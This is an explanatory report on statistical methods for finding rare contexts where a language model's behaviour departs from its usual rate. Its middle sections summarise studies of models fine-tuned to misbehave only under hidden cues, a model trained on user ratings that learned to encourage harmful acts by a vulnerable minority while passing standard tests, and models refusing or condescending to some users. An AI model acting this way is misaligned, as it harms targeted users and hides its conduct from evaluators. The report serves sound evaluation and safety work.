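# Detecting rare contexts where a model's behaviour departs from its typical pattern

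## What does it mean for a model to behave differently in a few contexts?

Developers learn how a large language model behaves by running it on many prompts and counting behaviours that a reader can recognise in a conversation, such as refusals, insults or false claims about finished work. They usually summarise the results as one average over all the test conversations. That average can stay low while the model behaves quite differently for one kind of prompt, one group of users or one product built on it. Finding such exceptions is a statistical problem, and much of the theory comes from fields where researchers studied it earlier, including genetics and economics.

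### Contexts, behaviour rates and graders

A context is a kind of prompt, a group of users or a deployment setting that the tester treats as one unit. Questions about medication could be a context, and so could all users who write in Portuguese, or one company's coding assistant. The tester chooses how finely to divide contexts. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of stock phrases that models overuse, proposes measuring the fraction of eligible responses that contain a phrase, separately for each combination of model, language and subject area. The same fraction can be measured for any behaviour. A context's behaviour rate is the value this fraction would approach over an unlimited number of conversations in that context. The fraction that a tester observes in a finite sample from that context alone is a direct estimate of the rate.

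The two differ partly because a language model can answer the same prompt in different ways. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token, and in most products it picks among them at random. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore assigns each fixed prompt an elicitation probability, which is the probability that a sampled response shows the behaviour. A context's behaviour rate is the average of its prompts' elicitation probabilities, with common prompts counting for more than unusual ones. One professional prompt writer interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand, hundreds of times, to find rare responses.

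A grader then decides whether each response shows the behaviour. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts graders into code, models and people. Code is fast and gives the same verdict every time, but it misjudges wording that its author did not foresee. A model can handle free text, but its verdicts can change from run to run, and someone has to check them against human judgement. People are slow and expensive. Turning responses into a rate can be simple. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), the researchers gave a model 10 inputs 10 times each, and a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled each of the 100 responses YES, NO or REFUSAL. The rate is the share of the 100 responses labelled YES.

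Other graders give a score, so the rate also depends on a cut-off. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic tool that generates test scenarios for a chosen behaviour, uses a model to score each conversation from 1 to 10 and counts scores of 7 or more towards the rate. The researchers tested 11 models as graders against human labels on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, and the runner-up had 0.75. GPT-5's scores varied a good deal when it graded the same transcript several times.

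When a search compares contexts, the pattern of a grader's errors matters more than their number. A grader that wrongly flags 2 in 100 harmless conversations makes every context appear to have a rate of at least 2%, but leaves the comparison between contexts mostly intact. If the grader misreads one dialect, however, the model will appear to behave differently in that dialect even when it doesn't. Gupta and colleagues found no systematic error in the few cases where Opus 4.1 and the human labels were far apart, but they traced some of them to highly technical or jargon-heavy transcripts, and jargon tends to differ between contexts. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) treats assigning text to categories as part of the measurement, which the tester should validate like any other part.

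### Typical for which prompts?

A tester who calls a behaviour typical has to specify the prompts over which it is typical. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) formally define the probability of a behaviour for a model and a distribution of prompts together, not for the model alone. They built several artificial prompt distributions and estimated how often models produced extremely long or repetitive output under each. The estimates varied substantially between distributions, and the researchers warn against reading any of them as a forecast of what users will see.

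Real traffic is another possible reference. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and have a new model write the next reply. The share of replies that a fixed grader flags is their estimate of how often such replies would occur in deployment. Their sample doesn't cover all traffic, because they left out business customers, programmers who use the API, and every conversation with a file attachment.

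Many safety tests use neither kind of reference. Their prompts are deliberately difficult, and testers often chose them because an earlier model failed on them. This is a sensible way to look for failures, but a rate of 30% on such prompts doesn't show whether 2% is normal elsewhere. Comparisons between contexts have the same problem. If a tester writes 100 tricky questions about medication but uses ordinary questions for every other subject, medication will look like an exception even if the model handles ordinary medication questions no differently. "The typical pattern" therefore means the behaviour rate that most contexts share when the prompts in each context come from a stated reference distribution. A deviating context is one whose true rate differs from that common rate.

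### Two ways to be rare

A behaviour can be rare because the context that provokes it rarely occurs. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concern programming, 1.9% relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% games or role-play. A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain about four from games or role-play, too few to learn how the model acts there. Rare contexts can still involve many people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's rough estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, which is 1.2 million of 800 million users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a 65 to 80% cut in responses that fell short of the desired behaviour, a figure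 that measures how the model responds within such conversations and doesn't depend on how common they are.

A behaviour can also be rare because random sampling seldom produces it, even on prompts that can bring it out. In both cases, the overall rate is the sum, over all contexts, of each context's share of the traffic times the behaviour's rate in that context. Different combinations of shares and rates can therefore give the same overall rate. Suppose one model misbehaves in every conversation of a context that makes up 1 in 10,000 conversations, and never elsewhere, while another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misbehaving in any conversation. Both have an overall rate of 0.01%. A tester who knows the first model's bad context needs only one conversation to catch the misbehaviour. No context makes the second model more likely to misbehave, so 100 attempts at any prompt have about a 1% chance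 of catching it.

Repeating the same prompt helps to separate the effect of the situation from that of random sampling. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times and found that scenarios with a very high or very low average score gave nearly the same score each time, while those in the middle varied more between runs. This is partly because a score with an average near the end of its scale has little room to vary. Still, it suggests that for many scenarios the outcome depends mostly on the situation and only a little on sampling. Eshra and colleagues removed the randomness by having the model always take its most probable next token, so each prompt gives one fixed response and any rare behaviour is due to rare prompts. Their results therefore exclude behaviour that appears only when a product samples at random.

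### Sparse and diffuse heterogeneity

A model's behaviour rate can vary across contexts in two ways. In sparse heterogeneity, most contexts share one rate and a few depart from it, perhaps by a lot. In diffuse heterogeneity, nearly every context has a slightly different rate, so there is no common rate to depart from.

The distinction comes from statistical work on other subjects. Moon, Schorfheide and Zhang (2023), in *Bayesian Estimation of Panel Models under Potentially Sparse Heterogeneity*, describe a core group of units with identical parameters and a set of deviators with their own values. Heterogeneity is sparse when *q*, the probability that a unit deviates, is near 0, and dense (their word for diffuse) when *q* is near 1. Their units were people in an American survey of earnings. Among people with long, unbroken careers, at most a few deviated from the common effect of experience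 on pay. In a broader sample with varied employment histories, almost everyone had their own value.

So the amount of variation a tester finds depends partly on the sample, and the same is likely to hold for language models. Four hundred variants of one customer-service prompt may well share a rate, but four hundred contexts that range over languages, professions and software tools are much less likely to. The variation can also depend on what the tester measures. Even in the samples where the effect of experience was nearly uniform, Moon and colleagues found that the size of people's income shocks varied widely. Similarly, a model could produce insults at the same rate in every context but make factual errors at a different rate in each.

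*Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) traces the idea of sparse effects to the 1980s. The idea is that few units differ from the rest and that nobody has an opinion beforehand about which ones do. The second part is often doubtful for language models, because testers usually suspect that conversations about self-harm carry more risk than conversations about recipes.

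### An example with 400 contexts

Suppose a tester divides a model's use into 400 contexts and collects 100 conversations at random from each, 40,000 in all. The grader makes no mistakes. The true behaviour rate is 2% in 396 of the contexts and 12% in the other 4. The tester doesn't know these rates and sees only how many conversations in each context showed the behaviour.

On average, the 396 ordinary contexts contribute 792 cases of the behaviour and the 4 deviating ones contribute 48, for a total of 840 in 40,000 conversations, or 2.1%. With no deviating contexts, the average would have been 2.0%. The model misbehaves six times as often in the four deviating contexts as elsewhere, but this raises the overall rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. Chance alone can easily produce an increase of that size. If every context had a rate of 2%, the total would average 800 with a standard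 deviation of 28, and it would be 840 or more about 8% of the time. The effect could be even smaller in deployment, because the example gives every context the same weight. If the four deviating contexts made up only 0.1% of real traffic, the overall rate would be 2.01%.

Two models can have the same average and spread even if only one of them has a few contexts that differ sharply from the rest. The true rates in the example have a standard deviation of about one percentage point. A second model whose true rates were spread evenly between 0.4% and 3.8% across 400 contexts would have the same 2.1% average and about the same standard deviation. But its heterogeneity would be diffuse, with no context near 12%.

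The tester has three tasks, which differ in difficulty. One is to decide whether any context deviates at all, which requires only a single judgement about all 400 counts together. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, retell a story by the statistician John Tukey in which a young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would give 12.5. They then prove that, when the number of units is very large, there is a range of cases in which one can reliably tell that some units deviate even though the data are too weak to estimate the deviations. A developer could use such a result to postpone a release and test further, without yet knowing which contexts deviate.

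Identifying which contexts deviate is harder, because each context must be judged mostly on its own count. A context with a true rate of 2% will show 6 or more cases in 100 conversations about 1.5% of the time. With 396 such contexts, about six will do so by chance, and they will appear in the tester's table alongside the four real exceptions.

The remaining task is to estimate how far each context deviates. A context that attracts attention because of its high count probably owes some of that count to chance, so its direct estimate tends to be too high. One common remedy is shrinkage, which moves every direct estimate towards a common value but risks understating how far the real exceptions deviate. Many versions of shrinkage use a prior and a posterior, two concepts from Bayesian statistics. A prior is a probability distribution over a context's behaviour rate that describes which rates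 the tester considers plausible before seeing that context's data. A posterior is the distribution the tester gets by combining the prior with the data.

A tester chooses between assuming sparse and diffuse heterogeneity by choosing a prior. Suppose the behaviour appears in 12 of 100 conversations in one context. If the tester expects about one context in a hundred to deviate, possibly by a lot, they can conclude that this is probably one of them. If they instead expect every context to be within a percentage point or two of the average, they will attribute most of the 12 cases to chance.

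## Do language models really misbehave only in particular contexts?

The clearest cases of sparse heterogeneity come from experiments in which researchers deliberately created the exceptions by training a model on data that was harmful in one narrow respect. The evidence from models trained for ordinary use is more mixed.

### Harmful training examples and their cues

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of chosen examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. One proposed remedy is to mix harmless examples in with the harmful ones. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this and two other remedies remove the misbehaviour or only confine it to prompts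 that resemble the harmful examples.

They first fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something dangerous, such as oleander leaves in baked cod, and every other recipe was safe. The fish recipes made up 10, 20 or 30% of the training data. The researchers then asked each model eight open-ended questions, 100 times each, both in an ordinary version and in one that mentioned fish or the sea. After training on 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% of the time to a question about making money quickly in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time to one about guests for a seafood dinner party. On the ordinary versions of these questions, the rate was 0%. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

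The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1. The main text gives a rate of zero on ordinary questions for every mixture, but the appendix reports misaligned answers from GPT-4.1 to several ordinary questions even with 10% fish recipes.

The researchers also mixed insecure code with helpful chat, which looks nothing like it. They tested the models with and without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) to format answers as a Python string. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with this system prompt, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without it, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. A tester who used only the standard questions would therefore see almost nothing wrong with a model that gives misaligned answers more than a fifth of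 the time when the system prompt is added. The exact wording of the prompt wasn't essential, since wrapping the question in code for a web application also raised the rate, as did a note that the user was a Python programmer, though by less.

A developer who notices emergent misalignment may try to train it away. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat, misaligned answers nearly vanished from the standard test. With the coding system prompt, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times higher than on the standard test. This comparison rests on few cases, since 0.41% is only about ten of the 2,400 answers (eight questions, each asked 100 times of three trained models).

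The remaining remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour look requested. This is meant to make the model link the behaviour to the instruction, without changing how it behaves in general. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", it gave misaligned answers even under harmless system prompts, such as one describing it as a "maximally truth-seeking AI". These harmless prompts did not cause misaligned answers in the original model.

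Another inoculation experiment produced stranger cues. The training data contained 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, all in one unusual format, and the inoculating instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When asked for their name in that format, models without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Without a system prompt, inoculated models almost never gave that answer, except in the one training run in ten where inoculation failed. With the inoculating instruction, they gave it nearly every time. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also produced the answer at substantial rates. A prompt to be funny when role-playing produced it in up to 90% of replies from some trained models and in none from others. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with a different inoculating instruction, only close variants of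 that instruction had any effect.

### Why dilution leaves a cue behind

Training makes the example answers more probable. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that it can do this either by changing how the model behaves in general or by tying a behaviour to features of the prompt. If every example is harmful, a general change fits them all. If most examples are harmless, becoming harmful in general would make those answers less probable, whereas poisoning only the fish recipes fits the whole set. Later training on good chat corrects misbehaviour in chat, but it contains few prompts that look like code templates, so it does little to correct misbehaviour on those prompts. The researchers offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and it fits their results well.

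The misbehaviour that remains extends beyond the subject of the harmful examples. A model trained on examples about poisoned fish gives bad advice about money, provided the question mentions the sea. If the cue is a format, such as a Python string, and the tester sorts prompts by subject, each context will contain a few of the affected prompts and no context will stand out.

These were all small fine-tuning runs on data designed to divide neatly, and the researchers call the set-up a toy. The experiments show that training can produce sparse heterogeneity, but not how often ordinary training does. Using a more realistic training process, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. The misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent, using tools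 to carry out tasks. Murray and colleagues (2026) have also traced unintended behaviours to unevenly formatted training data.

### Behaviour that depends on the user

A cue can also be a sign of who the user is. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to earn thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded the model for encouraging whatever harmful thing they wanted to do. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while behaving properly towards everyone else. Treating everyone alike would have lowered its ratings from one group or the other, so training rewarded telling them apart. On standard tests of toxicity and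 sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the trained model scored no differently from the original.

No real person took part. One language model wrote the users' backgrounds, with hints that those in the minority were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and another simulated the ratings. The result held when the backgrounds no longer described these users as gullible. Williams, Carroll and colleagues argue that realism matters less than it seems, because the effect requires only that a small share of real users would reward harmful answers. That is plausible, but it doesn't show whether any released model has learned to give such users harmful answers.

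Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested the released models GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B. They put a short biography of the user before each of 817 questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 school science questions, and compared the answers with those the models gave without a biography. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers of English. On the science questions, Claude's accuracy fell significantly for less educated users, while GPT-4's small decline could have been due to chance.

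Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, against 3.61% without a biography. Llama's refusal rate hardly changed, and GPT-4's was close to zero either way. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users and in under 1% of those to highly educated ones. Claude also did worse for highly educated users from Iran, but for those from China it scored higher than it did without a biography. So the experiment found both a sharp exception, in one model's refusals to one group, and a more general decline in accuracy that varied with the model, the questions and the user. Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that their generated biographies may exaggerate stereotypes, and that people don't usually introduce themselves to a chatbot like this.

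Later work mostly points to gradual differences. *Who's Asking?* (2025) found that three Claude models answered factual questions less accurately for sceptical, credulous and adversarial users than when the prompt described no user, and that the effects varied by model and type of user. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) made 190,911 variants of real writing requests at different levels of English and ran them through 34 open models. Response quality differed substantially between the least and the most fluent prompts. The models mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the request but didn't copy its misspellings. Fluency is a matter of degree and has several components, so a tester who treats "non-native speakers" as a distinct group is imposing a cutoff on a continuous scale.

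### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported what looked like an accidental version of these cues in DeepSeek-R1, a widely used Chinese model. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), it gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied only a phrase about the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It tried 121 such configurations and ran each task five times in each. Without any added phrase, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code. Lawfare gives 16% for a Western open model in the same tests. When the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's figure was 27.2% (68 of 250 responses).

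An increase of eight percentage points is modest for a search over so many configurations. If the true rate were 19% in all 121 and the responses were independent, the highest observed rate would typically be around 25% by chance. However, CrowdStrike reports that several phrases, including mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), had statistically significant effects. Its grader was a language model that agreed with a human on 91% of 85 responses. That sample is too small to check whether the grader's errors were spread evenly over the configurations.

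The figures also changed between releases. An earlier account, The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan queries*, gave an ordinary rate of about 23% and a rate of over 42% for projects linked to the terrorist group Islamic State.

In the LessWrong post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes failing to repeat the finding. The first test compared two of the prominent phrases with a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and found no noticeable difference. The result was the same with a simpler yes-or-no grader, and on 282 samples from a public security benchmark that inspects code with fixed rules. The smaller test is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding, because with 100 responses per condition, a true difference between 19% and 27% would reach significance at the 5% level less than a third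 of the time. With 282 it would do so nearly two-thirds of the time, so the benchmark result counts for more, although its tasks were different. The two groups also found different baseline rates. gersonkroiz found about 85% of the code vulnerable without any political phrase, which leaves little room for a phrase to make things worse. A commenter who read the responses agreed that they were insecure.

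If the effect is real, its cause is unknown. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment, in which training the model to follow the government's line may have given it negative associations with certain names. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* mentions a more mundane possibility, that the training data contained worse code from some regions. Ordinary differences in prompts also affect security. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) reports that vulnerabilities in Python, Java and C/C++ code became steadily more common as requests became less clear, complete and consistent.

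The evidence for political exceptions is stronger when the behaviour is refusal. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. CrowdStrike ran the published model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's own app could not have caused the refusals. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers differed clearly from those of other, mostly Western models on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, but not on 100 questions about sensitive American politics. A copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service didn't differ on either set, which is a good reason to count the deployment setting as part of the context. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found a larger gap in a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but only 18% of requests involving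 50 factually grounded criticisms of China. For ten of the 19 models tested, the drop was under ten percentage points. The researchers caution that some of the refusals may come from the provider's filters rather than the model.

### Small differences almost everywhere

The strongest evidence that model behaviour varies across many contexts, rather than only in a few, comes from research on prompt wording. Changes that preserve a prompt's meaning, such as different separators, capitalisation or a paraphrase, affect performance on a wide range of tasks. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews this work. In one study it covers, which evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks and over 6.5 million instances in total, paraphrasing changed the ranking of the models. In another, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points higher with the best prompt than with the worst.

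These differences are hard to reduce to a few describable contexts. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) described 50 prompts for model graders by six features, including length, syntax and the layout of the criteria, and tested whether any feature predicted how well different models agreed when they graded with the same prompt. None did better than a random grouping, though with only five paraphrases per family the test could have missed a modest effect. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), however, found that across 132,000 variations the more robust prompts tended to contain specialist terms and explicit instructions. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found that the template around a question usually changes the model's next-token scores more than the question does. Two products that use the same model with different templates could therefore differ slightly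 in many behaviours.

Most of these studies, however, measure correct answers rather than misbehaviour, and they compare single prompts, whereas a context contains many. If each context includes a good mix of wordings, much of the variation between prompts will average out, leaving little between contexts. Some of it may not average out, though. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reviews work which found that even strong models do much worse on their worst prompts, and that those prompts are often hard to predict. That looks like diffuse variation with a few large exceptions.

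### When is sparsity a fair description?

Sparsity is a fair description when the behaviour is nearly absent in most contexts and something in training ties it to a cue. This is true of the misaligned answers in the fish experiment, and probably of DeepSeek's refusals on Chinese politics. A near-zero rate helps because contexts can then differ only slightly in absolute terms. If most contexts had rates between 0.01% and 0.03%, some rates would be three times as high as others, but 100 conversations from any of these contexts would almost always contain no instance of the behaviour, so treating the rates as equal would do no harm.

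The idea that a model misbehaves only in particular contexts is mainly a convenience when the behaviour is common and changes by degrees, as accuracy, response quality and code security seem to. One can still call the worst few contexts deviating, but how many count depends on the cut-off. The striking cases also don't show how many such exceptions a typical model has, because researchers mostly planted the cue themselves or, like CrowdStrike, tested cues they already suspected.

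Even small variation in rates between ordinary contexts affects what a tester sees. In the example with 400 contexts, about six ordinary ones show 6 or more cases by chance if they all have a rate of exactly 2%. If their true rates instead vary around 2% with a standard deviation of one percentage point (following a beta distribution, a common choice for rates), about 16 do. Some of these 16 would have true rates of 3 or 4%, and practically none would be near 12%. A tester who assumed that ordinary contexts share one rate would still have all 16 to investigate alongside the four real exceptions.

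## How much testing does it take to find a deviating context?

The simplest way to look for deviating contexts is to test each one separately. For every context, the tester works out how likely an ordinary context would be to show at least as many cases of the behaviour by chance. This probability is the context's p-value, and the tester flags the context if it is small enough. In the example with 400 contexts, suppose for now that the tester knows the common rate to be 2%. The number of cases in 100 conversations from an ordinary context then follows a binomial distribution. The p-value of a context with *k* cases is the sum of

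C(100, *j*) × 0.02^*j* × 0.98^(100 − *j*)

over every *j* from *k* to 100. Six cases give a p-value of 1.5%, which would be fairly convincing for a single context but not for one of 400.

### The Bonferroni correction

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. A tester who accepts a 5% risk over all 400 contexts flags a context only if its p-value is at most 0.05/400, or 0.000125. This works because the probability of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the tests' separate false-alarm probabilities, even if the tests are related.

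Nine cases in 100 give a p-value of 0.00019, which is slightly too high, and ten give 0.00003, so a context needs at least 10 cases to be flagged. A context with a true rate of 12% reaches that number 77% of the time. On average the tester finds three of the four deviating contexts, and finds all four in only 36% of samples.

Smaller deviations are much harder to find. A context with a rate of 4%, twice the common rate, produces 10 or more cases in 100 conversations less than 1% of the time. To find it 80% of the time, the tester would need about 1,400 conversations per context, or 560,000 in all. Unusually good behaviour is also hard to detect, because 13% of ordinary contexts produce no cases in 100 conversations.

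In practice the tester has to estimate the common rate. The average over all 400 contexts would be about 2.1%, which leaves the threshold at 10 cases. Variation among ordinary contexts matters more. If their true rates vary around 2% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, at least one ordinary context reaches 10 cases in about 43% of samples, compared with 1.4% if they all share one rate.

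One solution is to test against a range of acceptable rates. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, give the example of testing whether a model writes overlong summaries "at most 20% of the time". If the tester in this report's example accepted any rate up to 4%, the bar would rise to 14 cases, and a context with a rate of 12% would reach it only 31% of the time. Another solution, used by geneticists and in Donoho and Jin's 2015 review, is to rescale all the test scores by their observed mean and standard deviation. This works better for weak effects than for strong ones. In this report's example, the four deviating contexts would raise the standard deviation of the counts from 1.4 to 1.7, which would make those contexts somewhat harder to detect.

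### Allowing some false alarms

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. A tester who plans to investigate every flagged context may accept a few false alarms to find more of the real exceptions. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged contexts. The tester chooses a limit *q* for this rate, sorts the *n* p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *q* × *k*/*n*. The tester then flags the *k* contexts with the smallest p-values.

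Suppose the four deviating contexts show 15, 12, 11 and 9 cases, and the highest counts among ordinary contexts are 8 and 7.

| Rank *k* | Cases in 100 | p-value | Limit if *q* = 5% | Limit if *q* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.000000002 | 0.000125 | 0.00025 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.0000008 | 0.00025 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.000006 | 0.000375 | 0.00075 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.00019 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.00093 | 0.000625 | 0.00125 |
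| 6 | 7 | 0.0041 | 0.00075 | 0.0015 |

With *q* at 5%, the tester flags exactly the four deviating contexts, including the one with 9 cases that Bonferroni would miss. With *q* at 10%, it also flags the ordinary context with 8 cases. This is not unusual, since at least one ordinary context reaches 8 cases in about three samples out of ten.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with *q* at 5% would find a given deviating context about 86% of the time, compared with 77% for Bonferroni. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports a similarly modest gain on simulated yes-or-no evaluation data, where Benjamini-Hochberg found 26% of the true effects and Bonferroni found 21%.

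The limit on the false discovery rate holds on average over repeated samples, so the share of false alarms in any one sample can exceed it. In the table, one of the five contexts flagged at the 10% limit is a false alarm, a share of 20%. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applied the procedure to all 166 of its tests with *q* at 5%, and 77 passed. About four of the 77 could be false, but the procedure doesn't identify which ones. Giving each context its own probability of deviating requires a Bayesian model. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many deviating contexts the tester misses.

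The procedure is valid if the tests are independent or positively dependent, meaning roughly that a high count in one context makes high counts in others more likely. Positive dependence is plausible when contexts share prompts or a grader. The guarantee also requires correcting for every comparison made, as the sycophancy paper does for all 166 of its comparisons. A tester who tried 400 contexts but corrected only for the 20 most interesting ones would lose the guarantee.

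### What does a count of zero rule out?

If a behaviour occurs at rate *p* in a context, the probability of seeing no cases in *N* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the bound is about 3/*N*. This result is known as the rule of three.

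In the running example, just over 50 ordinary contexts will show no cases in their 100 conversations. The rule gives each of them an upper bound of 3%, so a count of zero makes a rate of 12% very unlikely but doesn't show that a context has a below-average rate. To show that one context's rate is below 0.1%, the tester needs 3,000 conversations without a case, or 1.2 million for all 400 contexts.

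Even then, the 95% confidence applies to each bound separately. If all 400 contexts had a true rate of 3%, about 19 of them would show no deviation in 100 conversations. A tester who wants 95% confidence that all 400 bounds hold can apply Bonferroni here too, replacing 0.05 with 0.000125. The 3 in the rule of three then becomes about 9, so 100 conversations per context give a bound close to 9%.

Pooling the data gives a much tighter upper bound, but only on the average rate across contexts. If none of the 40,000 conversations contained the behaviour, that bound would be 0.0075%. One context with a rate of 3% and all the others at zero would produce an average of 0.0075%.

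Dividing the model's use more finely leaves fewer conversations in each context. Suppose the tester spreads the same 40,000 conversations over 4,000 contexts, with ten in each. A context with a rate of 12% now has a 28% chance of showing no cases, and a count of zero leaves an upper bound of 26% on the rate (the rule of three is only approximate for so few trials). The Bonferroni threshold is 5 cases in ten, which such a context reaches 0.4% of the time. Fine divisions can isolate a narrow exception that a broad context would dilute, but only if the tester can run enough conversations in each part.

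The rule also assumes that the conversations are a random sample from the context. A hundred responses to the same prompt bound that prompt's elicitation probability but provide little information about the context's other prompts. To get a bound below 3/*N* without more data, the tester must assume something about how the unseen cases relate to those already seen.

### Many small deviations

Testing each context separately works only if at least one stands out. If many contexts deviate slightly, there may be too many fairly high counts even though no single count is remarkable. The higher criticism statistic measures this excess. It compares the number of contexts that are significant at a given level, such as 5%, with the number expected by chance, repeats this at every level and keeps the largest discrepancy.

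To compute it, the tester sorts the *n* p-values and writes p(*i*) for the *i*-th smallest. If every context is ordinary, a share of about p(*i*) of the p-values should be that small, whereas the observed share is *i*/*n*. The tester calculates

√*n* × (*i*/*n* − p(*i*)) / √(p(*i*) × (1 − p(*i*)))

for each *i* up to *n*/2 and takes the maximum. Donoho and Jin recommend skipping p-values below 1/*n*, because a single tiny one can make the statistic very large by chance. With this change, they found by simulation that for 1,000 tests the maximum exceeds 3.17 only 5% of the time when nothing deviates. For 125,000 tests the critical value is 3.30, so it hardly depends on *n*.

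Higher criticism adds little in the running example, because Bonferroni already flags at least one of the four deviating contexts in over 99% of samples, which is enough to show that some exist. Skipping the smallest p-values would discard most of this evidence and leave a typical higher criticism score of only about 3. Higher criticism is useful when there are more deviating contexts and each deviates less.

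The theory in Donoho and Jin's 2004 paper describes when that is. Each context's score is the number of standard errors by which its direct estimate exceeds the common rate. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Scores of ordinary contexts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A share *n*^(−β) of the contexts deviate, and their scores have the same standard deviation but mean √(2*r* log *n*), where log is the natural logarithm.

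The exponent β measures rarity. When it lies between ½ and 1, fewer than √*n* contexts deviate, too few to shift the overall average noticeably. The number *r* measures the strength of the deviation relative to the highest score expected by chance among *n* ordinary contexts, which is about √(2 log *n*). If *r* is below 1, the deviating contexts typically score lower than the highest-scoring ordinary ones.

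As *n* grows, there is a sharp boundary between what a tester can and can't detect:

- for β between ½ and ¾, detection requires *r* > β − ½;
- for β between ¾ and 1, it requires *r* > (1 − √(1 − β))².

Above the boundary, some test has a combined probability of false alarm and miss that falls to zero, but below it no test does better than ignoring the data. Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary and does not require the values of β or *r*. Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg need *r* to exceed (1 − √(1 − β))² in both ranges of β, so they need a larger *r* than higher criticism only when β is below ¾. In the running example β is about 0.77, which is why Bonferroni detects the exceptions so well.

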